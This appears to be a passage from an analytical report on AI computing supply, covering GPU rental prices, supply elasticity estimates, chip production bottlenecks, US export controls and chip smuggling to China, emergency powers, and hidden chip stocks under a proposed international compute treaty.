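Supply and demand both seem to have responded little to price in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users cut back. SemiAnalysis has a stake in the market, since it arranges rentals and sells price data, but its evidence on supply is specific. When it asked providers for only 64 Hopper GPUs, half of the providers were sold out. Customers kept their on-demand machines, which they could return at any time, even as prices rose. Leading developers renewed their leases on old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the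 market. A shortage can therefore reduce the number of chips on offer, because tenants hold on to chips they fear they won't get back.

Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that in early September 2026 a customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month H100 lease but could not find any servers. Batches of servers were going for 85,000 yuan at about that time.

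A single buyer usually does better than this, because it can take chips from others. For a buyer that uses a share s of the total:

elasticity facing the buyer = (supply elasticity + (1 − s) × other users' demand elasticity) ÷ s

With the same elasticities of 0.05 and 0.3, a buyer using 5% of the total faces a supply elasticity of 6.7 and could get 30% more computing power by paying a price roughly 5% higher. A group of buyers using half of the total faces an elasticity of 0.4, so getting 30% more would require a price about 75% higher. One company's success in renting chips quickly is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if all of its rivals tried at once.

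### Rents from 2023 to 2026

Prices depend on lease length and on whether the cloud company can take the machines back, as it can with spot machines but not with on-demand ones. One-year contracts mostly serve smaller AI companies, while four- or five-year leases go mainly to leading developers, often for 24,000 GPUs or more.

The table shows hourly rental prices per H100 from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The composite combines posted prices with surveys of contracts and gives extra weight to the largest clouds.

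| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
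| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

One-year rents fell by more than 40%, from a midpoint of about $3 during the 2023 shortage to $1.70 in October 2025. They then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35, while the composite barely moved. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change their posted prices, so those prices tend to lag the contract market. In the on-demand market, the share of machines rented is a better early signal than the price.

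Blackwell rents rose faster. Tunguz (2026) reported in April that they had risen 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. He also reported that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Broadband Breakfast's 48% rise for "Nvidia compute time" that month is probably the same figure. On-demand rents for the B200 peaked at $6.11 on 30 May, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), which cites the price tracker Ornn.

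Tunguz also argues that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. If so, a forecaster could use spot prices as an early warning, but the evidence comes from a short period with only one large surge.

By October, Ornn's data showed rises since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200's advantage over the H100 is its memory, so the surge was evidently strongest for chips that can serve large models. A single elasticity calculated for all chips in H100e would hide most of this variation.

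The next table separates the autumn 2026 figures by type of lease.

| Lease | Chip | Date | Price or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand, Nebius's posted price | H100 | From 1 October | $4.50, up from $3.85 |
| On-demand, Nebius's posted price | B200 | From 1 October | $8.50, up from $7.15 |
| Median advertised price, 34 providers | H100 | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| Actual transactions with neoclouds | H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 |
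| On-demand, Ornn | B200 | 8–24 November | Down 8.8% |
| Rental contracts, SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300 | November | Down 10% on October |
| Three to five years, one buyer | Two Blackwell chips | November | Up to 20% below October's average |
| Multi-year, one unnamed executive | Nvidia's most advanced chips | November | Down 30–40% in a few weeks |

The Nebius prices come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and the two other October figures are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius was asking 64% more for an H100 than neocloud customers were paying on average. The SemiAnalysis figure comes from IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, and the other November figures are from NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays reporting by The Information. Each of the steepest falls comes from one person's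 account, so 10% is the safer figure for November.

Multi-year leases are not always cheaper than short ones. The data firm Silicon Data found in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure future chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In China in October, a five-year H100 lease was offered at 84,000 yuan a month per server, 3% below a one-year lease in another region, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. With so small a discount, the owner presumably doesn't expect rents to fall much.

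### Estimating an elasticity

The obvious method is to divide the change in capacity by the change in price. The rise in one-year H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 can serve as an example:

- The rent went from $1.70 to $2.35, a rise of 38%.
- A stock growing 2.5-fold a year grows by about 47% in five months.
- 47% ÷ 38% gives an elasticity of about 1.2.

This would mean that owners respond strongly to price within months, which is hard to reconcile with a market that had sold out. For the year before, the same calculation implies that owners offered far more computing power because the price fell, which makes no sense. Between the last quarter of 2024 and December 2025, the one-year rent fell by 14%, from $2.00 to about $1.73, while the stock tripled. Dividing logarithms, which is better for changes this large, gives ln(3) ÷ ln(0.86), or about −7.

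Neither number is a supply elasticity, because buyers had ordered most of the chips that arrived in those months long before, and those chips would have come whether rents rose or fell. In 2025 supply grew slightly faster than demand and rents fell; in early 2026 demand grew faster and rents rose. Since both the supply and demand curves shifted, a line between two observed pairs of price and quantity follows neither curve. In the rent formula above, with elasticities adding up to 0.35, rents rise 38% if demand outgrows scheduled supply by only about 13%.

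A better estimate would compare capacity with what people expected before the price changed. This can be done roughly with SemiAnalysis's forecasts of North American data-centre capacity for the end of 2026. In the six months to June, the forecasts changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones. One-year H100 rents rose 39% between December and April. Even if all the revisions were upward and caused by higher rents, the supply elasticity would be between 0.03 and 0.13.

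This estimate covers buildings and power in one region, not chips, and it would understate how responsive supply is if the forecasts were revised too slowly. But it is at most about a tenth of the naive figure, so it fits the reports of shortages much better.

Economists would prefer to use an event that raises demand without directly changing supply. An AI product's unexpected success is a good candidate. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter at the start of 2026, and the chips that arrived in those months had been ordered before the boom. The forecaster measures how far rents and capacity each departed from their earlier trends after the event, then divides the change in capacity by the change in rents.

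This works only if nothing else disturbs supply at the same time, but in early 2026 rising memory prices did. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Supply therefore probably responded to rents alone somewhat more strongly than the raw numbers indicate.

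Price data is improving. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy launched 16 daily assessments of GPU rents, covering on-demand and interruptible rentals of four Nvidia chips. Quantity data is weaker, because no one publishes how many GPUs are rented each week.

That gap makes it hard to explain the fall in rents in November. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) that SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. For most of 2026, almost all new capacity had gone into five-year contracts, and almost no leases under three years were available. Then an Nvidia programme with several small cloud companies began bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly for leases of one to three years, and buyers could book blocks of 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027. If all 600 megawatts is IT power, it would run about 0.7 million H100e, or 3% of the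 chips running in mid-2026. Although that is a small share of the world's stock, it is large compared with the few chips available on short leases.

Others suspect that demand has weakened. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that companies' spending on AI has slowed sharply because the price of tokens has plunged, even though they use more of them. Some AI companies are reselling rented computing power they don't need, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. At Haight Street Compute's in-person event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers, NOWnews reports. That split is weak evidence of lower demand, because such an event attracts people with contracts to sell.

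If new supply pushed rents down, customers should now be renting more GPUs than in October, whereas a fall in demand should mean they are renting fewer. SemiAnalysis says that deals have picked up at the lower prices, which favours the supply explanation, though it gives no volumes. Elon Musk says that rents are still rising for large, well-networked blocks and falling only for blocks of under about 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so it gains if people believe this. However, Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company had just cut its rates for small customers, which fits the pattern Musk describes.

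### Packaging, memory and wafers

Any larger response has to come from making more chips, and the scarcest of the three main inputs (advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging) limits how many can be made. The times in the table are rough judgements. The information on bookings comes from AI Central in July 2026 and the Bulgarian news site Fakti in the autumn.

| Input | Time through an existing line | Time to add capacity | Bookings in 2026 |
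|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3–5 months | 2–4 years | TSMC's 3-nanometre lines fully committed through 2026; Samsung's 4-nanometre lines full through 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4–6 months | 2–3 years | Micron had contracted more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 deliveries, counting all types of memory |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 months | 1–3 years | TSMC sold out to the end of 2026, with waits running into 2027 |

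Even a buyer with a slot on every production line waits 8–11 months for chips to be deployed. Wafers and memory can be produced in parallel, so that stage takes as long as the slower of the two, 4–6 months. Packaging adds 1–2 months, and deployment takes another three. A buyer without slots also has to wait for one or take someone else's.

Existing factories can still shift towards AI. Revenue from high-performance computing, which is mostly AI chips, grew 20% at TSMC in the second quarter of 2026 and made up 66% of the company's wafer revenue. Samsung's lines have also moved from phone processors to AI chips. But if TSMC turned all its other production over to high-performance computing at the same revenue per wafer, revenue from it would rise by only about half, and much of that other production uses older equipment that can't make leading AI chips.

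Memory makers face the same choice between products. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory prices rose about sixfold in a year. Such a large increase with little extra output suggests that the short-run elasticity of supply is very low. Optical components for networks are also in short supply. Coherent, which makes them, has filled nearly all of its 2027 capacity, and some customers are already reserving capacity for 2028.

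Even with full order books, chip factories may not expand as fast as they can or sell everything they make. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were planning their output on the assumption that the same few customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would buy huge volumes from each of them. He said supply was still short, but that there are limits to demand and to how fast companies can build data centres.

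Chipmakers' sales plans can overlap. If a developer with power for 5 gigawatts of chips discusses 4 gigawatts with each of three chipmakers, the three may prepare to supply 12 between them. A forecaster who added up their sales plans would get more than double the true figure. The plans Altman had in mind are large. AMD forecasts revenue growth of more than 80% in 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to building 12 gigawatts by 2030.

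Altman may also have wanted to lower expectations of what OpenAI will buy. 世界新聞網 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI struggled in its latest funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. That would make Altman's warning more credible as a sign that some orders will shrink, though it may not apply to other buyers. If orders do shrink after the new factories open, rents will fall because supply can't adjust quickly, which is also why they rose in 2026.

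The following values are a reasonable starting point for forecasting the world total. Only the six-month row is based on any measurement, which comes from revisions to SemiAnalysis's forecasts. The rows for longer periods are guesses based on how long factories and power connections take to build.

| Period | What can respond | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Idle chips and work that owners can pause | 0–0.05 |
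| Six months | Racks in warehouses, sites close to completion, chips due for retirement | 0.03–0.15 |
| Two years | Production lines switched to AI chips, new packaging lines, sites already planned | 0.2–0.6 |
| Five years | New factories and power plants | 1 or more |

On these values, a 50% rise in rents would add 1.5–7.5% to running capacity within six months, or 0.4–1.9 million H100e on a base of 25 million. Scheduled deliveries add far more, because a stock growing 2.5-fold a year grows by 58% in six months.

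### Folding@home

Computers outside data centres could also respond to a surge in demand. Millions of people own graphics cards, and in 2020 many lent theirs to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. Its appeal for help against Covid-19 produced one of the best-measured surges of computing power from hardware people already owned.

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic, and more than a million joined within about three months, roughly a doubling every 18 days (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale to predict dramatic spike opening and cryptic pockets across the proteome*). At the peak, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores were running at once, together performing 1.01 × 10^18 operations per second. The project publicised a figure of 2.4 × 10^18 because it converted GPU speeds into the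 equivalent for ordinary processors. For part of March, volunteers' machines waited because the project's servers could not hand out work fast enough.

Capacity peaked in April 2020, and most of the increase had gone within a year as volunteers lost interest or wanted their computers back. The volunteers were unpaid, so the episode can't be used to estimate a price elasticity. It does show that people will quickly lend hardware for a cause they care about, but that it is hard to keep them contributing.

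Folding@home's peak computing power was also small by today's standards. An H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second at the 32-bit precision that such simulations mostly use, so the peak matched about 15,000 H100s, or less than 0.1% of the chips running in mid-2026. Home graphics cards are faster now, so a similar appeal today would raise more computing power.

Few AI tasks could use volunteers' home computers. Folding@home splits its work into many separate simulations, each of which runs on one machine for hours and sends back a small result. Machines training a large model, however, have to exchange updates constantly. Sending one full set of updates for a 1.6-terabyte model would take about 35 hours over a 100-megabit home connection, compared with about two seconds over an H100's NVLink connection. Researchers have found ways to compress updates and exchange them less often, but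 home machines are still far behind a data centre.

Serving a large model on volunteers' computers is difficult. A model that takes up 1.6 terabytes would need about 160 cards with 10 gigabytes of memory each, all passing data over home connections while a user waited. Companies would also be reluctant to send their models to strangers' computers. Volunteers' machines are better suited to small, divisible jobs, such as running models that fit on one card, testing them on many separate questions or producing training data with them. A forecaster should count consumer hardware only for those jobs.

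## How supply responds to policy

Higher rents take months or years to increase the supply of computing power. A government can change within days who may use existing chips, although it can't speed up the production of new ones. The longest record of such changes comes from US limits on exports of AI chips to China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly tightened and loosened since 2022.

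### The export rules since 2022

| Date | Decision | Nvidia's sales to China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences for the A100 and H100 | About a fifth of revenue, from versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | US extends the rule to those versions | A small share until February 2024, then about 13% from the H20 |
| April 2025 | US requires licences for the H20 | From $4.6 billion in a quarter to almost nothing |
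| July 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume, but China restricts imports | About $50 million in the quarter to October |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | US allows H200 sales case by case | Minimal until July 2026, then $2.4 billion in the quarter to October |
| November 2026 | US restricts rentals abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | None in Nvidia's forecast |

The 2022 US export rule hardly reduced Nvidia's chip sales to China. Nvidia replaced the A100 and H100 there with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast but had slower links to other chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 20% of Nvidia's revenue through late 2023. China lost almost no computing power as measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), but clusters of these chips were less suitable for the largest training runs.

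BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered the new versions too and took effect on 16 November 2023, according to National Law Review (2023). Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of chips ahead of the rule, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. Washington told Nvidia to stop shipping in October, about three weeks before the rule took effect, so most of the chips ordered never reached China. A forecaster estimating how much a country has stockpiled should therefore count deliveries rather than orders.

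Sales figures show modest buying ahead of the April 2025 H20 ban. Nvidia earned $4.6 billion from the H20 that spring, about 40% more than in an average quarter of the previous year. At roughly $11,400 each, that is about 400,000 chips, or only about 60,000 H100e. However, the H20 has more memory than the H100, and the H100e figure greatly understates how well the H20 serves models.

The reversal in July 2025 restored almost none of these sales, because Beijing began restricting H20 imports. The H200 had the same problem. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent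 testing, a 25% tariff and a cap at half the number of chips shipped to American customers.

By May 2026 the US had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). Yet in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries that Beijing approved reached China in August. James reported that most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

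Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number the US had approved. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission. Nvidia's reported sales would account for less than a fifth of them. Either Nvidia and its distributors still hold most of these chips and have not recorded them as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

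Chips that Nvidia has not yet sold are not part of the delivered stock, so a forecaster should list them separately. They could be put to use quickly. If the estimate of 600,000 H100e is right, one decision in Beijing would give Chinese companies about half as much computing power as they legally owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia could also sell the chips outside China, where H200 rents more than doubled in 2026.

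### Rented capacity and Chinese chips

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting American chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies a fifth of China's computing power and a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, of what China can use to train the most advanced models. In April ChinaTalk had put the share of total computing power at more than a third, so these estimates depend heavily on the model used.

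IFP's estimates are similar. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that IFP expected rentals abroad to supply 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts these rentals at about 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027.

IFP made that forecast before BIS changed the rules. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the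 number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

The rule also affects chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using installed chips to serve these customers. Operators already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

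Companies reacted before that deadline. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that banks slowed four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data centres that serve Chinese companies. Lin cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year if it lost all its capacity abroad.

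How much rented capacity Chinese companies lose depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk's model finds that for every 10 percentage points of rented capacity the rule stops, China's computing power for frontier training falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The six months in ChinaTalk's title would therefore correspond to stopping about half of the rented capacity. The rule exempts chips that run only commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see. This could be a large gap, because DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform.

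The rule could cut the supply that Chinese developers can mobilise by up to 1.2 million H100e, but it removes no chips from Johor and leaves the world's operational stock unchanged. If landlords found new tenants, other users would gain the same amount, nearly 5% of the chips running worldwide in mid-2026. Some chips would probably sit idle for a while first. In The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a property consultant in Johor says that investors there have become more selective.

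Chinese chips are the other main substitute. Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 volume, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Those chips would provide about 1 million H100e if they matched the average speed of its 2025 chips, which is close to the size of the rented pool. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's.

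Some buyers have turned to weaker American products that the export rules allow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Counts of AI chips that cover only flagship data-centre models would miss these cards. As with the 2023 orders, the cards add nothing to supply until Nvidia delivers them.

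### Chips that reach China despite the rules

Smuggling grew from almost nothing to a major source of China's computing power in about two years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of controlled chips would enter China that year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The table compares later estimates from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), in thousands of H100e, with 90% ranges in brackets.

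| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The three estimates may agree more closely than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS model.

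Public allegations of chip diversion to China add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, which is a rough minimum for the true total. About half comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch AI estimates that investigators have found only about a quarter of all diverted chips (range 10–80%), and is almost certain that the true total is above 300,000.

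Smuggled chips are already counted in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the sales when it delivered them. A forecaster who adds them to China's stock has to subtract them from the country that reported importing them. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the chips Chinese companies held at the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips are probably less useful for large training runs than legally bought ones. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and a buyer would need hundreds of such orders to build a cluster the size of Colossus 1. Bigger smuggling schemes moved whole servers in much larger numbers, so some smuggled chips could well be in large clusters. Chinese developers could already be using many of the rest to run models, which needs only small groups of chips.

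### Data centres built but little used

Many Chinese data centres were reportedly underused while smugglers were bringing in chips. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that companies and local governments had announced hundreds of AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese media claims that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Many of the developers had no experience with AI. Some built in remote western provinces with cheap electricity, too far from users for services that need quick responses. Others installed clusters designed for training just as demand was shifting towards running models.

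ChinaTalk based the 20% share of chips in use in its demand estimate on conversations and a commonly quoted range, so the figure does not confirm the media claims. It also counts chips in transit, in reserve and not yet switched on as unused, and many of those could not be put to work immediately.

Prices suggest that much of the useful surplus was gone by 2026. H100 servers were hard to lease in China by September, and by the end of October an H200 server cost about three times as much as a year earlier. Such prices would be unlikely if four-fifths of China's good Nvidia chips were idle. The machines still idle are probably older, in small clusters, badly located, or built with chips that can't run customers' software.

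Foreign customers may have taken some of the rest. The blogger kdwalmsley writes in *"Experts" wrong again* that start-ups across Asia now rent capacity in Chinese data centres, partly because a signal takes only 33 milliseconds to travel from Shantou to Singapore and back. This is weak evidence, since the post was written to show that Western analysts were wrong about China, but foreign demand would fit the rise in prices.

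A forecaster might therefore treat up to four-fifths of these sites' capacity as available to mobilise in early 2025 for work that suited them, but only a small part of it in late 2026. An emergency order could connect the sites to a national network, as Chinese officials have proposed, but could not give them faster links or more memory.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The best-measured forced relocation of computing equipment began in May and June 2021, when the Chinese authorities shut down Bitcoin mining, in which specialised machines (not AI chips) compete to solve puzzles for a reward. Anyone can estimate the total speed of the world's mining machines from how quickly miners add new blocks to Bitcoin's public ledger, so the ban's effect was visible almost day by day.

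The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 44% of Bitcoin mining in May 2021. Between mid-May and early July, the network's speed fell from roughly 180 to 90 exahashes per second (an exahash is a million trillion guesses). It returned to its May level in December, five months after the low point. The US share of mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August.

Machines moved even more slowly than that recovery implies, because part of the increase came from new machines that manufacturers were delivering throughout. In the Cambridge data, China's share jumps from zero in August to over 20% in September, which suggests that some miners had never left and had hidden their location for a time. A forecaster who assumed that every machine crossed a border within seven months would overestimate how quickly installed machines can be moved.

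An AI cluster would be much harder to relocate than cryptocurrency-mining machines. A mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts, works alone and needs only a basic internet connection, so its owner can ship it to any country with cheap electricity and run it in a converted container. Each rack of Nvidia's newest chips draws nearly 50 times as much power and needs liquid cooling, and technicians have to reconnect the racks through a fast network before they can train a large model. Miners also have no customers whose service a move would interrupt, and their machines need no export licence.

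Seven months is therefore closer to a minimum for moving AI hardware between countries. Renting out chips where they are is much faster. If Johor's data centres lose their Chinese tenants, an American or Japanese company could take over the machines in weeks, provided it has the software, a contract and a use for chips in Malaysia.

### What emergency powers allow

In an emergency, a government might want to direct computing capacity already running in its own country. In the United States, the main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fulfil certain government orders before all others. These orders can cover services as well as goods, so an agency could in principle make a cloud company supply chip time promised to another customer. The government still pays, and the Act protects companies that break other contracts to comply. Such an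 order would override the take-or-pay contracts that delay ordinary transfers for years.

Under the US Defense Production Act, a company normally has to accept a government order only for things it already supplies. The Act gives no general power to seize data centres. The part that allowed the government to take property expired in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The president can also control how scarce goods are distributed across the market, but must first find that they are essential to national defence and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

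The best-known uses of the Act involving AI did not redirect any chips. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report large training runs and clusters, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military use of its Claude models. That dispute concerned the terms for using a model, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would be willing to commandeer hardware or how long that would take.

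An order to pause research and training could have freed roughly 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, if the five leading developers were using half of their 6.1 million for that work, the same share as OpenAI. The chips would be available within hours or days, with skilled staff and working software already in place. No other source could provide so much so quickly. The political and legal decisions would probably take longer than the technical work.

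Emergency powers can also reduce the supply of computing power. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Department authorised grid operators to call on data centres' backup generators to support the grid. Forecasts for a crisis that also strains the electricity supply should not assume that every operational chip will keep running.

Other governments have comparable laws. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property through emergency regulations. The European Union's Chips Act lets the European Commission give priority to certain orders during a declared shortage, but this power applies to chip factories and would not free any installed chips. China's 2010 law on national defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property. Beijing could use it to direct the chips inside China, but not those that Chinese companies rent in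 Malaysia. The 1.2 million H100e of rented capacity would be most at risk in the kind of crisis in which Beijing would want to mobilise it.

Governments can redirect their own machines without special powers, but those machines are small. El Capitan in California has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, JUPITER in Germany about 24,000 Nvidia chips and Isambard-AI in Britain about 5,400. Each chip is roughly one H100e, so the three machines together have about a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 1. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, work its owners would be reluctant to stop. The public supply could grow, since the US Energy Department announced plans in 2025 for a machine with 100,000 Blackwells, or about 250,000 H100e.

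### Chips outside an international limit

Some researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI computing and place large clusters under inspection. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cover clusters above 16 H100e. Its success would depend on how many chips a state could hide and how quickly it could start using them.

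Analysts can estimate the hidden stock by comparing the chips that should exist with the chips that inspectors can find. Inspectors could miss smuggled chips, chips that domestic factories made without reporting them, and declared chips that the owner has moved. Smuggling estimates give a starting point for the first group. For China at the end of 2025, subtracting the 300,000 H100e in publicly alleged cases from Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate leaves about 360,000 H100e that nobody outside had traced. Using the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range instead gives about zero and 1.3 million.

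Domestic production adds a similar uncertainty, because the highest and lowest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 400,000 H100e. An inspector who accepted a false declaration near the low end could miss that much computing power.

Even Nvidia has difficulty locating the chips it has sold. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could account for the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US added it to a trade blacklist in November 2026. Nvidia now plans to require cloud companies outside the US to use software that reports where its chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The software already monitors over 100,000 chips, compared with the roughly 7 million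 Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

The next table shows what hidden stocks of different sizes could do, assuming the chips work together at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The lower power figure in each row is for new chips and the higher one for H100s.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | IT power needed | Time to perform 10^25 operations | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
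| 10,000 | 8–15 MW | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 83–145 MW | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 360,000 | 300–520 MW | 10 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1.3 million | 1.1–1.9 GW | 3 hours | 11 days |

These times leave out assembly. Chips scattered among many owners would first need buildings, power and a network, which would probably take at least three months, the time an ordinary deployment takes. For a limit of 10^25 operations, assembly would take almost all of the time in every row but the first, so the exact number of hidden chips would hardly matter. The number would matter a great deal for a limit of 10^27, because the running time varies from 11 days to 4 years.

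The largest chip stocks are harder to hide because they use so much electricity. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts needs visible substations and cooling, whereas 10,000 H100e would fit inside an ordinary data centre. A state could spread its chips over dozens of such data centres, but a single training run over long-distance links would be slower than the table implies. It could still use the chips for work that divides easily, such as running many copies of an existing model.

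Waiting would not solve the problem of hidden chips either. Owners usually retire chips because better ones are available, so a state that could not buy better ones would keep the old ones running. If only 1% of them failed each year, about 95% would still work after five years. The hidden stock would shrink mainly relative to the rest of the world's stock, and only if the treaty let others keep building.

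A treaty verifier should therefore plan around the top of the range, and might treat 1 million H100e or more as possible for China. That number is very uncertain because it combines smuggling estimates that span a fivefold range with disputed production figures. For a country that neither makes AI chips nor has a large illegal market, the upper limit based on trade records would probably be far lower.

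### Whether controls reduce usable supply

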